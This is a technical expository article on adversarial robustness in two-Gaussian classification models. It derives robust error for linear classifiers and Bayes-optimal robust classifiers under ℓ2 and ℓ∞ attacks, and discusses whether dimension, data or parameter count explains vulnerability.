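# Robust error in Gaussian-mixture classification, and whether concentration of measure explains why larger models are easy to attack

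## The two-Gaussian model and how robust error is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The input is usually a photograph. An attacker alters the pixels by amounts a viewer would hardly notice, and a classifier that had labelled the picture correctly now gives it another label, often with high confidence. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) credits the observation to Szegedy and colleagues, who described it for neural networks in 2013.

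The change needed to cause an error can be surprisingly small compared with random noise that does little harm. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) calculates this difference for the simplest kind of model, one with a flat decision boundary. If noise with standard deviation 0.1 in every coordinate makes this model fail 1% of the time, the nearest failure is only about 0.23 from the clean image. A typical noisy copy is about 5.54 away in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures.

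Several explanations have been proposed, but it is hard to choose between them using real photographs because nobody can write down the distribution that photographs come from. This also means nobody knows how well the best possible classifier would do. A mixture of two Gaussians is a crude stand-in for images, but its distribution is known and every quantity of interest has a formula.

### The model and its two error rates

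Write $d$ for the number of coordinates in an input. To generate one example from the two-Gaussian model, toss a fair coin for the label $y$, then draw the input $x$ from a Gaussian centred at $y\mu$:

$$y = \pm 1 \text{ with probability } \tfrac12 \text{ each}, \qquad x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu, \Sigma).$$

The two classes are Gaussians with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, one centered at $\mu$ and the other at $-\mu$. When $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$, the Gaussians are isotropic, meaning that their standard deviation is $\sigma$ in every direction. Statisticians have long used this model under the name discriminant analysis, and Dan and colleagues credit Schmidt and colleagues (2018) with proposing it for studying adversarial attacks. Some authors let one class be more common than the other.

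The standard error of a classifier $f$ is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example, $\Pr[f(x) \neq y]$. For the robust error, an attacker who sees $x$, $y$ and $f$ may add a perturbation $\delta$ before the classifier answers:

$$\text{robust error}(f) = \Pr\big[\text{there is a } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \text{ and } f(x+\delta) \neq y\big].$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm. An $\ell_2$ budget caps the ordinary length of $\delta$. An $\ell_\infty$ budget caps the largest change to any single coordinate, so the attacker may alter every pixel at once by up to $\varepsilon$. The same $\varepsilon$ can therefore allow perturbations of very different lengths. A common $\ell_\infty$ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who changes all 3,072 coordinates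 by that amount moves the image by $0.03 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 1.7, in $\ell_2$ length.

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, also write robust error in a form that is often easier to reason about. For each class $y$, they start with the region where $f$ gives the wrong answer and add every point within $\varepsilon$ of it. Robust error is the probability that a point $x$ from class $y$ lands in this enlarged region, averaged over the two classes. This form doesn't refer to an attacker, and it shows that robust error depends on how fast the probability of the enlarged regions grows with $\varepsilon$.

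Robust error compares the classifier's answer with the label set by the original coin toss, however far the attacker moves the point. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) instead compares the answer with the true label of the perturbed input, and notes that the two definitions agree as long as small perturbations never change the true label. In the two-Gaussian model, a perturbed input has no true label, since any $x$ could have come from either cloud. If an attacker with a large budget moves a point from the middle of one cloud to the middle of the other, the classifier's new answer is sensible but still counts as an error.

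### The robust error of a linear classifier

A linear classifier has a weight vector $w$ and answers with the sign of the score $w\cdot x$. (It could also have an offset, but with equally common classes placed symmetrically about the origin there is no need for one.) On a clean example it is right when $y\,w\cdot x > 0$. After the attacker adds $\delta$, this signed score becomes

$$y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) = y\,w\cdot x + y\,w\cdot\delta.$$

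Only the last term is in the attacker's hands, and the attacker wants it as negative as possible. Hölder's inequality sets the limit:

$$|w\cdot\delta| \le \|\delta\|_p\,\|w\|_q, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

and for every $w$ some $\delta$ reaches it. The worst shift is therefore exactly $-\varepsilon\|w\|_q$. The norm $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual norm of $\|\cdot\|_p$, and it measures how much an attacker can get out of the weights.

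For $\ell_2$ attacks, the dual norm is also $\ell_2$. The attacker moves the input a distance $\varepsilon$ along $w$ in the direction that reduces the margin, so $\delta = -y\varepsilon w/\|w\|_2$. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the dual norm is $\ell_1$, the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker shifts each coordinate $j$ by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that reduces the margin, which lowers it by $\varepsilon|w_j|$. In both cases $\delta$ doesn't depend on $x$, so the same perturbation is worst for every member of a class. This property is peculiar to linear classifiers and is a large part of why they are tractable.

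So the classifier withstands every attack within the budget when $y\,w\cdot x > \varepsilon\|w\|_q$. The left side is a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean $w\cdot\mu$ and variance $w^\top\Sigma w$, whichever class the example came from. Standardising it gives

$$\text{robust error}(w) = \bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_q}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $\bar\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, state the same formula in terms of accuracy, for any $p \ge 1$ and any covariance.

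The formula is exact in every dimension. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the standard error. Multiplying $w$ by a positive constant doesn't change the robust error, which depends only on the direction of $w$. When $\varepsilon\|w\|_q$ equals $w\cdot\mu$, the robust error is one half, and for larger $\varepsilon$ the classifier does worse than random guessing.

With round clouds the cost of an attack is easy to read off. An $\ell_2$ attacker lowers the argument of $\bar\Phi$ by $\varepsilon/\sigma$, whatever the weights and whatever the dimension. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker lowers it by

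$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2},$$

and the second factor runs from 1, when a single coordinate carries all the weight, up to $\sqrt d$, when all coordinates carry the same. Spreading the weight thinly is a good way to average out noise, and it is also what gives an $\ell_\infty$ attacker the most to work with.

The same algebra explains the numbers from Ford and colleagues. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ in a random direction typically shifts the score by about $\varepsilon\|w\|_2/\sqrt d$, because most of it is perpendicular to $w$. An attacker can shift the score by the full $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, which is about 55 times as much in 3,072 dimensions. Noise that causes an error only 1% of the time must shift the score by 2.33 standard deviations to reach the boundary, and 55 divided by 2.33 is about 24, the ratio of 5.54 to 0.23.

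### A worked example in two dimensions

As an example, we can compare two classifiers on spherical Gaussians with $\mu = (2,1)$, $\sigma = 1$, and an attack budget of $\varepsilon = 1$. One classifier uses both coordinates, with $w = (2,1)$, and the other uses only the first, with $w = (1,0)$.

For $w=(2,1)$, the mean score $w\cdot\mu$ is 5 and its standard deviation is $\sqrt5\approx2.24$. With no attacker, the argument of $\bar\Phi$ is $5/2.24 = 2.24$. An $\ell_2$ attacker lowers the mean score by $\|w\|_2 = 2.24$, so the argument becomes $(5-2.24)/2.24 = 1.24$. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker lowers it by $\|w\|_1 = 3$, so the argument becomes $(5-3)/2.24 = 0.89$. For $w=(1,0)$, the mean score is 2, and the standard deviation and both norms are 1, so either attack lowers the argument from 2 to 1.

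| Classifier | Standard error | Robust error, $\ell_2$ | Robust error, $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w=(2,1)$ | 1.3% | 10.8% | 18.6% |
| $w=(1,0)$ | 2.3% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The classifier that uses both coordinates is better on clean data and against $\ell_2$ attacks, but worse against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, because an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can shift the second coordinate by its class mean of 1 without weakening the attack on the first. This shift removes all the information the second coordinate carries about the class and leaves its noise. An $\ell_2$ attacker has to split a limited perturbation between the two coordinates, so shifting the second weakens the attack on the first.

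The effect becomes drastic in high dimension. Dan and colleagues compare two means that both have $\ell_2$ length 6, with $\Sigma = I$ and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $6/\sqrt d$. One mean is $(6,0,\dots,0)$, and the other has $6/\sqrt d$ in every coordinate. With $w=\mu$ and no attacker, the error is $\bar\Phi(6)$ in both cases, about one in a billion. Under attack, the error for the concentrated mean is $\bar\Phi(6 - 6/\sqrt d)$, which is still negligible when $d$ is large. The error for the spread-out mean rises to $\bar\Phi(0) = 1/2$, and Dan and colleagues show that no other classifier can do better. At $d = 3072$ this budget is about 0.11 per coordinate, a ninth of the noise's standard deviation.

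### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

The formula above applies only to linear classifiers, which are a small family. For a classifier with a curved or broken-up boundary, we need to know how fast an arbitrary set grows when we enlarge it.

The classical isoperimetric problem asks which region of the plane, among all those of a given area, has the shortest boundary. The answer is a disc. The Gaussian version replaces area by the probability that a standard Gaussian point lands in the set, and the answer is no longer a ball. It is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. Among sets of equal probability, half-spaces gain the least when one enlarges them by a given distance. In symbols, let $\gamma$ be the standard Gaussian distribution on $\mathbb{R}^d$ and let $A_\varepsilon$ be the set of points within $\ell_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ of $A$. Then for every measurable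 set $A$

$$\gamma(A_\varepsilon) \ge \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\gamma(A)) + \varepsilon\big),$$

with equality when $A$ is a half-space. Here $\Phi = 1 - \bar\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For round clouds with standard deviation $\sigma$, replace $\varepsilon$ by $\varepsilon/\sigma$.

If a set has probability 1%, enlarging it by one standard deviation raises its probability to at least $\Phi(-1.33)$, or 9.2%, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = -2.33$. A half-space attains this minimum exactly. If the set consists of two opposite tails of 0.5% each, the enlarged set has probability 11.5%, because it expands at two boundaries. The lower bound does not depend on the dimension $d$.

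Sudakov and Tsirelson proved the inequality first, according to *Robust dimension free isoperimetry in Gaussian space* (2012), and Borell (1975) proved it independently in *The Brunn-Minkowski Inequality in Gauss Space*. Borell's argument starts from Poincaré's remark that if points are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius $\sqrt m$ in $m$ dimensions, the distribution of their first $d$ coordinates approaches a standard Gaussian as $m$ grows. Caps are the sets that grow least on the sphere, and in the limit they become half-spaces.

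Prescott and colleagues extend the inequality to any covariance and any $\ell_p$ distance with $p\ge2$, including $\ell_\infty$. The gain $\varepsilon$ becomes $\varepsilon/\|\Sigma^{1/2}\|_p$, where $\|\Sigma^{1/2}\|_p$ is the most that $\Sigma^{1/2}$ can stretch a vector in the $\ell_p$ norm. The extension is a valid lower bound, but it is generally hard to tell whether any set attains it. For $\ell_\infty$ distance and $\Sigma = I$, a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to a coordinate axis attains it. This fits the linear formula, where the factor $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$ is smallest when $w$ has only one nonzero coordinate.

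### Input dimension, sample size and parameter count

Three numbers describe the size of a learning problem: the input dimension $d$, the number of training examples $n$ and the number of parameters $N$. The claim that larger models are easier to attack means that robust error rises with $N$, or with the ratio $N/n$, which measures overparameterisation. A linear classifier is a poor test of this claim because it has one weight per input coordinate, so $N = d$ and adding a parameter also increases the input dimension.

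The literature does not always distinguish the two. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi let $n$ and $d$ grow together with the ratio $n/d$ fixed, and call the inverse ratio $d/n$ overparameterisation. This correctly counts parameters per example, since the classifier has $d$ weights and $n$ training examples. But removing training data also raises $d/n$, without changing the model. If $d/n$ rises because there are more coordinates, each new coordinate adds its own noise and its own share of the class mean, and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can perturb it too. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi tie the attacker's budget to $\|\mu\|_p$ so that the attacker's power does not drift as $d$ grows.

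Without such a rule, one can produce almost any trend. Suppose $\Sigma = I$, $\mu$ has length 3 spread evenly over all coordinates, and the $\ell_\infty$ budget stays at 0.05. Suppose also that the classifier uses the true mean, $w=\mu$, so training and limited data play no role. The robust error is then $\bar\Phi(3 - 0.05\sqrt d)$, which is 0.6% at $d = 100$, 50% at $d = 3600$, and about 98% at $d = 10{,}000$. A graph of robust error against the number of weights would climb steeply, but it would provide no evidence about overparameterisation.

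The simplest model that separates the counts is the random-features model, a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. Training adjusts only the second layer, so $N$ can change without changing the inputs. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, analyse this model for regression, with $n$, $d$ and $N$ growing in proportion. They find that high overparameterisation can hurt robust generalisation in adversarially trained models (those fitted to the worst perturbation of each training example). This gives some support to the suspicion about large models, at least in one setting with one kind of training.

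### The question

There are four possible reasons why a given classifier is easy to attack. The first is the data distribution. If the clouds lie close together relative to the budget, even someone who knows $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ exactly will do badly. The second is high-dimensional geometry. Prescott and colleagues report that others have argued that the fundamental cause is concentration of measure, the property that nearly all points lie close to any set of non-negligible probability. The third is a shortage of examples. The linear formula does not contain $n$, but $n$ affects the result through $w$, since a classifier learned from few examples points in a somewhat wrong direction. The fourth is the parameter count, which also acts only through the function that training produces.

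These causes can operate together, and they call for different remedies. More data cannot help if the clouds overlap, nor can a smaller network if the geometry of the input space causes the vulnerability. An experiment can settle the narrower question of whether vulnerability grows with $N$, but it must vary only $N$ and keep the distribution, $d$, $n$, the training method and the budget fixed.

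## The lowest robust error any classifier can reach

The Bayes-optimal robust error is the lowest robust error any classifier can reach, even one designed with exact knowledge of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ and unlimited computing power. This part of a classifier's robust error is unavoidable, and the rest comes from the choice of that particular classifier. The Bayes-optimal robust error does not depend on the number of training examples or parameters.

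### Why the point-by-point rule fails

Without an attacker, the best classifier assigns each point $x$ to the class most likely to have produced it. This classifier is easy to find because the answer at one point doesn't affect the score at any other, so each point can be handled separately. With an attacker, an input counts as correct only if the classifier gives the right answer everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of it. Each answer then affects the score of all the neighbouring inputs, so the points can no longer be handled separately.

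Dobriban and colleagues illustrate the problem with three Gaussian classes on a line, centred at $-\mu$, 0 and $\mu$ with variance 1. The outer classes each make up 35% of the data and the middle class 30%. With $\mu = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the point-by-point rule assigns the interval from $-0.35$ to $0.35$ to the middle class and has a standard error of 39.8%. Every point of that interval is within 0.4 of its edge, so an attacker can cause an error on any middle-class input by pushing it out of the interval. The interval also brings the decision boundaries closer to the outer classes, which makes them easier to attack. The rule's robust error is 58%. A classifier that splits the line at 0 and never predicts the middle class has a slightly higher standard error of 41.1% but a robust error of only 49%.

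*Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2024) splits robust error into the standard error and a "nonlocal perimeter", which is the probability that an input is classified correctly but lies within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary. The point-by-point rule minimises only the standard error.

### The optimal classifier for ℓ2 attacks

For two classes with isotropic noise, Dobriban and colleagues found the exact minimiser. Take $\sigma = 1$, let $\pi$ be the share of examples with label $+1$, and suppose $\varepsilon < \|\mu\|_2$. Then an optimal classifier is

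$$f^*(x) = \text{sign}\!\left(\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\mu\|_2}\Big)\,\mu\cdot x - \frac q2\right), \qquad q = \ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the ordinary Bayes rule. The attacker's whole effect is to shrink $\mu$ by the factor $1-\varepsilon/\|\mu\|_2$, as if each class mean had moved a distance $\varepsilon$ towards the other. When the classes are equally common, $q = 0$ and the shrinking doesn't change the sign, so $f^*$ is just the sign of $\mu\cdot x$. For noise of any standard deviation $\sigma$, its robust error is then

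$$\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|_2-\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

With $\sigma=1$, $\|\mu\|_2 = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the lowest possible error rises by a factor of 17, from $\bar\Phi(3)$, or 0.13%, to $\bar\Phi(2)$, or 2.3%. With $\|\mu\|_2 = 6$ and the same $\varepsilon$, it rises by a factor of about 290, but only from one in a billion to three in ten million. When $\|\mu\|_2 = 3$, the lowest possible error reaches one half at $\varepsilon = 3$ and stays there for larger $\varepsilon$. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, point out that for these larger values a classifier that gives every input the same label is optimal, while the sign of $\mu\cdot x$ does worse than chance.

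Dobriban and colleagues also express the attack's effect as an equivalent amount of random noise. In the example above, the attack makes the problem exactly as hard as adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.12 to every coordinate would. In 3,072 dimensions, this noise typically has length 62, whereas the attacker's perturbation has length 1.

The formula for the optimal error does not contain the dimension $d$. Adding a coordinate of pure noise, whose mean is zero in both classes, changes neither $\|\mu\|_2$ nor the optimal error. High dimension makes an attack look small compared with random noise, but in this model it does not raise the lowest robust error under $\ell_2$ attacks.

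### How the proof works

Dobriban and colleagues prove that a flat boundary achieves the lowest robust error of any boundary. Given an arbitrary classifier, they construct a linear one whose robust error is no higher.

The arbitrary classifier answers $-1$ on a region $A_-$ and $+1$ on a region $A_+$. Its standard error is $a = P_+(A_-)$ on the positive class and $b = P_-(A_+)$ on the negative class, where $P_+$ and $P_-$ are probabilities under the two classes. We replace $A_-$ by a half-space $H_- = \{\mu\cdot x \le c_1\}$, with $c_1$ chosen so that $P_+(H_-) = a$. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among sets of equal probability, half-spaces gain the least probability when enlarged by $\varepsilon$, so robust error on the positive class does not go up. We replace $A_+$ in the same way by $H_+ = \{\mu\cdot x \ge c_2\}$, with $P_-(H_+) = b$.

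The two half-spaces came from separate choices, however, and there might be a gap between them in which the new classifier has no answer. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from hypothesis testing, rules this out. Suppose we want a set with a fixed probability under one distribution and as much probability as possible under another. The lemma tells us to collect the points where the second distribution's density is largest relative to the first's. For two isotropic Gaussians that ratio depends only on $\mu\cdot x$, so the best set is a half-space perpendicular to $\mu$, which is what $H_-$ is. Hence

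$$P_-(H_-) \ge P_-(A_-) = 1-b,$$

and adding $P_-(H_+) = b$ gives a total of at least 1. Two half-spaces that face each other and have total probability at least 1 leave no gap. If they overlap, put a single boundary anywhere in the overlap, and both error regions shrink.

So for any classifier, there is a linear one with $w = \mu$ whose standard and robust errors are no higher. The construction does not depend on $\varepsilon$, so the same linear classifier is at least as good for every budget below $\|\mu\|_2$.

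We still have to choose the threshold $c$. If we measure position along $\mu$, the classes have means $\pm\|\mu\|_2$. An attack can make the classifier mislabel a positive input when the input's position is below $c + \varepsilon$. This is as likely as an unattacked input from a class centred at $\|\mu\|_2 - \varepsilon$ falling below $c$. The same holds for the negative class with the signs reversed. Choosing the threshold is therefore an ordinary classification problem between two Gaussians with closer means. Fisher's linear discriminant solves this problem and gives the formula for $f^*$.

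### Other norms: pairing inputs that an attacker can make identical

The isoperimetric argument works neatly because the noise and the $\ell_2$ ball are both round. For other attacks and covariances, *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) uses a different argument. It starts from the fact that if an attacker can turn a positive input and a negative input into the same point, the classifier must misclassify one of them, because it gives only one answer at that point.

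If four equally likely inputs lie on a line, with positive ones at 0 and 5 and negative ones at 1 and 9, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move both 0 and 1 to 0.5. A classifier gives that point only one label, so it gets at least one of the two inputs wrong, and its robust error is at least 25%. The attacker can't move any other positive and negative inputs to the same point, so some classifier gets the remaining three right and reaches the minimum of 25%.

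For continuous distributions, one has to pair up the probability of the two classes instead of individual inputs. Optimal transport is the theory of the cheapest such pairing. Bhagoji and colleagues charge nothing for a pair that the attacker can bring together and 1 for a pair that the attacker cannot. If $C$ is the lowest achievable total charge, a share $1-C$ of the probability sits in indistinguishable pairs, and with equally common classes

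$$\text{Bayes-optimal robust error} = \frac{1-C}{2}.$$

The pairing implies that the error is at least this large. The harder part of their theorem is proving that some classifier always reaches this bound. The theorem does not assume the data are Gaussian, and they also applied it to pairs of image classes.

In the two-Gaussian model there is a natural way to form the pairs. Choose an allowed shift $z$, move every positive input by $-z$ and every negative input by $+z$, and pair the points that now coincide. The shifted clouds have means $\pm(\mu - z)$. Write $\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$, which measures the length of $v$ in standard deviations of the noise. The clouds then share probability $2\bar\Phi(\|\mu-z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}})$, and every classifier must fail on half of it. The attacker picks the shift that brings the clouds closest together, so for balanced classes the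 lowest robust error is

$$\bar\Phi\!\left(\min_{\|z\|_p\le\varepsilon}\|\mu-z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\right).$$

In the earlier example, the shifts move the means from $\pm3$ to $\pm2$. The shifted distributions overlap by 4.6%, and the lowest robust error is half of that, 2.3%.

A linear classifier reaches this bound. Let $z^*$ be the minimising shift and take $w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu - z^*)$, the ordinary Bayes weights for the shifted clouds. Because $z^*$ is a minimiser, no other allowed shift has a larger product with $w$, so $w\cdot z^* = \varepsilon\|w\|_q$. Putting this into the linear formula for robust error gives

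$$\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot(\mu-z^*)}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right) = \bar\Phi\big(\|\mu-z^*\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\big).$$

Dan and colleagues restate the theorem in this form and call twice the minimum distance, $2\|\mu-z^*\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio. Without an attacker, it reduces to the standard signal-to-noise ratio, $2\|\mu\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, which is the distance between the class means in standard deviations of the noise. The lowest robust error is $\bar\Phi$ of half the adversarial ratio. They also use this ratio to state how fast one can learn a robust classifier.

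### ℓ∞ attacks erase weak coordinates

For $\ell_\infty$ attacks and isotropic noise, the minimisation splits into one small problem per coordinate. The attacker may move each class mean by up to $\varepsilon$ in coordinate $j$ and wants to leave as little of $\mu_j$ as possible. If $|\mu_j| > \varepsilon$, an amount $|\mu_j| - \varepsilon$ survives. Otherwise nothing does. Statisticians call this operation soft-thresholding:

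$$\eta_\varepsilon(\mu)_j = \text{sign}(\mu_j)\,\max(|\mu_j|-\varepsilon,\,0).$$

The optimal weights are $w = \eta_\varepsilon(\mu)$, and the lowest robust error is $\bar\Phi(\|\eta_\varepsilon(\mu)\|_2/\sigma)$.

In the earlier example, with $\mu = (2,1)$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, soft-thresholding gives $(1,0)$. The classifier that uses only the first coordinate is therefore optimal among all classifiers, with a robust error of 15.9%. When $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the optimum is $(1.5, 0.5)$, which keeps the second coordinate but gives it less relative weight than $\mu$ does. Its robust error is 5.7%, compared with 5.9% for $w=(2,1)$ and 6.7% for $w=(1,0)$.

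Weak coordinates matter more when there are many of them. Suppose one coordinate has a class mean of 3, another 1,600 have a class mean of 0.1 each, and $\sigma = 1$. Together the weak coordinates carry more signal than the strong one, since $1600\times0.1^2 = 16$ and $3^2 = 9$. With no attacker, the best error is $\bar\Phi(5)$, about 3 in 10 million. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 can erase all 1,600 weak coordinates at once, which raises the best achievable error to $\bar\Phi(2.9)$, or 0.19%. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute this increase to a mismatch between the attacker's norm and the shape of the noise.

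The same formula applies to Dan and colleagues' concentrated and spread-out means, which both have length 6 and so a standard signal-to-noise ratio of 12. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ reduces the effective length of the spread-out mean to $6 - \varepsilon\sqrt d$. At the budget Dan and colleagues use, $\varepsilon = 6/\sqrt d$, the two clouds coincide, so the adversarial ratio is 0 and the lowest robust error is one half. The same budget leaves the concentrated mean with a ratio of $12 - 12/\sqrt d$. In 3,072 dimensions, its lowest robust error is about two in a billion, close to the error of $\bar\Phi(6)$ without an attacker. At half the budget, the spread-out mean still has an effective length of 3 and a lowest robust error of 0.13%.

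Dimension affects the lowest achievable robust error here through the factor $\sqrt d$, but only when the class signal is spread over many coordinates. Two problems with the same $d$ and the same standard error can therefore differ in their lowest achievable robust error by a factor of hundreds of millions.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

With balanced classes, isotropic noise and $\ell_2$ attacks, the classifier with the lowest standard error also has the lowest robust error. Bhagoji and colleagues show that this holds more generally when the attacker's ball has the same shape as the noise, because the attacker's best shift then points along $\mu$ and leaves the direction of the optimal weights unchanged. When the shapes differ, or one class is more common than the other, different classifiers usually minimize the two errors.

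Class imbalance makes clean accuracy and robust accuracy conflict even for round noise and $\ell_2$ attacks. Dobriban and colleagues plot a case with $\|\mu\|_2 = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and only 20% of examples in the positive class. The formula for $f^*$ puts the ordinary threshold at 0.69 along $\mu$ and the robust threshold at 1.39, which is beyond the mean of the positive class. Shrinking the means makes the input less informative, so the robust classifier relies more on the class proportions and assigns less of the input space to the rarer class. It mislabels 65% of clean positive inputs, while the ordinary Bayes rule mislabels 38%. Under attack, however, the Bayes rule has an error of 20.8%, slightly worse than the 20% from always answering $-1$.

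For any classifier, some linear classifier with $w=\mu$ does at least as well on both errors, so varying the threshold gives every efficient trade-off between them. More data, a larger network or a better training algorithm cannot improve on these trade-offs.

Unequal noise creates a conflict for $\ell_2$ attacks even when the classes are balanced. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives the optimum in a convenient form. Instead of $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, the optimal weights are

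$$w = (\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \text{where } \tau \text{ solves } \tau\|(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\|_2 = \varepsilon.$$

These are the ordinary Bayes weights for data with extra noise of variance $\tau$ in every direction. For balanced classes, $w$ keeps the same direction as in the ordinary rule only if the noise has equal variance in every direction where $\mu$ has a nonzero component. Suppose $\mu = (2, 0.3)$ and the noise variances are 1 and 0.01. The second coordinate has a small class mean but very little noise, so the ordinary rule gives it 15 times the weight of the first. An attacker with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ can cancel that mean completely, and the robust optimum gives the second coordinate only 1.9 times the weight of the first.

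The table compares the two optimal classifiers in these examples and in the $\ell_\infty$ example with 1,600 weak coordinates.

| Cause of the conflict | Classifier | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance, $\ell_2$ | Standard optimum | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| | Robust optimum | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Unequal noise, $\ell_2$ | Standard optimum | 0.016% | 13.5% |
| | Robust optimum | 0.59% | 2.9% |
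| Many weak coordinates, $\ell_\infty$ | Standard optimum | 0.00003% | 4.1% |
| | Robust optimum | 0.13% | 0.19% |

Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, derive the exact condition under which accuracy and robustness do not conflict for balanced classes and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. If the noise is independent across coordinates, all the nonzero entries of $\mu$ must have the same absolute value, and that value must be at least $\varepsilon$. They consider such symmetry implausible in practice. Even without a conflict, the lowest robust error can be high. Dan and colleagues' spread-out mean satisfies the condition, so the standard optimum is also the robust optimum, but a small $\ell_\infty$ budget still raises its error sharply.

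Choosing the classifier with the lowest robust error can raise the standard error. For small budgets, Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues bound this increase by a constant times $\varepsilon^2$. With $\mu = (2,1)$ and isotropic noise, the increase is less than 0.002 percentage points at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 0.008 points at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. They take the bound as a sign that robust classifiers with near-perfect accuracy are possible in principle, and note that practical algorithms rarely achieve this. For isotropic noise, however, the constant contains the term $d - \|\mu\|_1^2/\|\mu\|_2^2$, which can grow with the dimension when the entries of $\mu$ are uneven. In the example with 1,600 weak coordinates, a budget of 0.1 is too large for the bound to apply. The standard error there rises by only 0.13 percentage points, but this increase is more than 4,000 times the original error.

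A slight class imbalance can raise the standard error of the optimal robust classifier, even though classification ordinarily gets easier as one class becomes more common, since guessing that class is right more often. When all entries of $\mu$ have the same size and the noise is independent across coordinates, imbalance has this effect once $\varepsilon$ exceeds half that size.

Other two-class distributions have no such explicit account, but the conflict shrinks as the budget does. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that Morris and Murray proved, under regularity conditions, that the optimal robust decision regions approach the ordinary Bayes region on any closed and bounded set as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

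### Which results cover every classifier

A theorem about the best linear classifier does not show whether a neural network with a curved boundary could do better. The results above differ on this point.

| Setting | Attack | Optimal among | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, any proportions, isotropic noise | $\ell_2$ | All classifiers | Dobriban and colleagues |
| Two balanced classes, any shared covariance | Any $\ell_p$, $p\ge1$ | All classifiers | Bhagoji and colleagues |
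| Two classes, any proportions, isotropic noise | $\ell_\infty$ | Linear classifiers (all classifiers if $\mu$ has one nonzero entry) | Dobriban and colleagues |
| Two classes, any proportions, any shared covariance | $\ell_\infty$ | All classifiers | Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues |
| Three classes with means on a line, isotropic noise | $\ell_2$ | Classifiers with two parallel flat boundaries | Dobriban and colleagues |

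Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues closed the gap for imbalanced classes under $\ell_\infty$ attacks with the shifting argument. The attacker moves each class's Gaussian by the best fixed shift, and no classifier can have a robust error lower than the ordinary Bayes error of the shifted Gaussians.

Dobriban and colleagues partly answer whether a very different classifier could come close to the optimum. Their result covers one-dimensional data and decision regions made of intervals wider than $2\varepsilon$. If such a classifier's robust error is close to the Bayes error without an attacker, its regions must be close to half-lines. The result is therefore informative only when the attacker's budget is small enough for robust error to get near that level.

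The theory is much less complete for three classes. In the opening example, a middle region narrower than $2\varepsilon$ protected no middle-class input, and removing such a region is always better. The best two flat boundaries therefore either coincide or lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, and a tiny change in the class proportions can make the optimum jump between these arrangements. Dobriban and colleagues conjecture that these classifiers are optimal among all classifiers, but they proved it only when the middle class is sufficiently rare. Their two-class proof does not extend to three classes because it replaces any classifier with a flat one that is no worse on each class separately. They give a three-class classifier that has no such replacement, though its total robust error is 71%, far above the 50% of the best flat boundaries. Jumps also occur outside the Gaussian setting. *Statistical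 Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) constructs a sequence of three-class distributions whose optimal robust error is always 1/3, while the distribution they converge to has an optimal robust error of 2/3.

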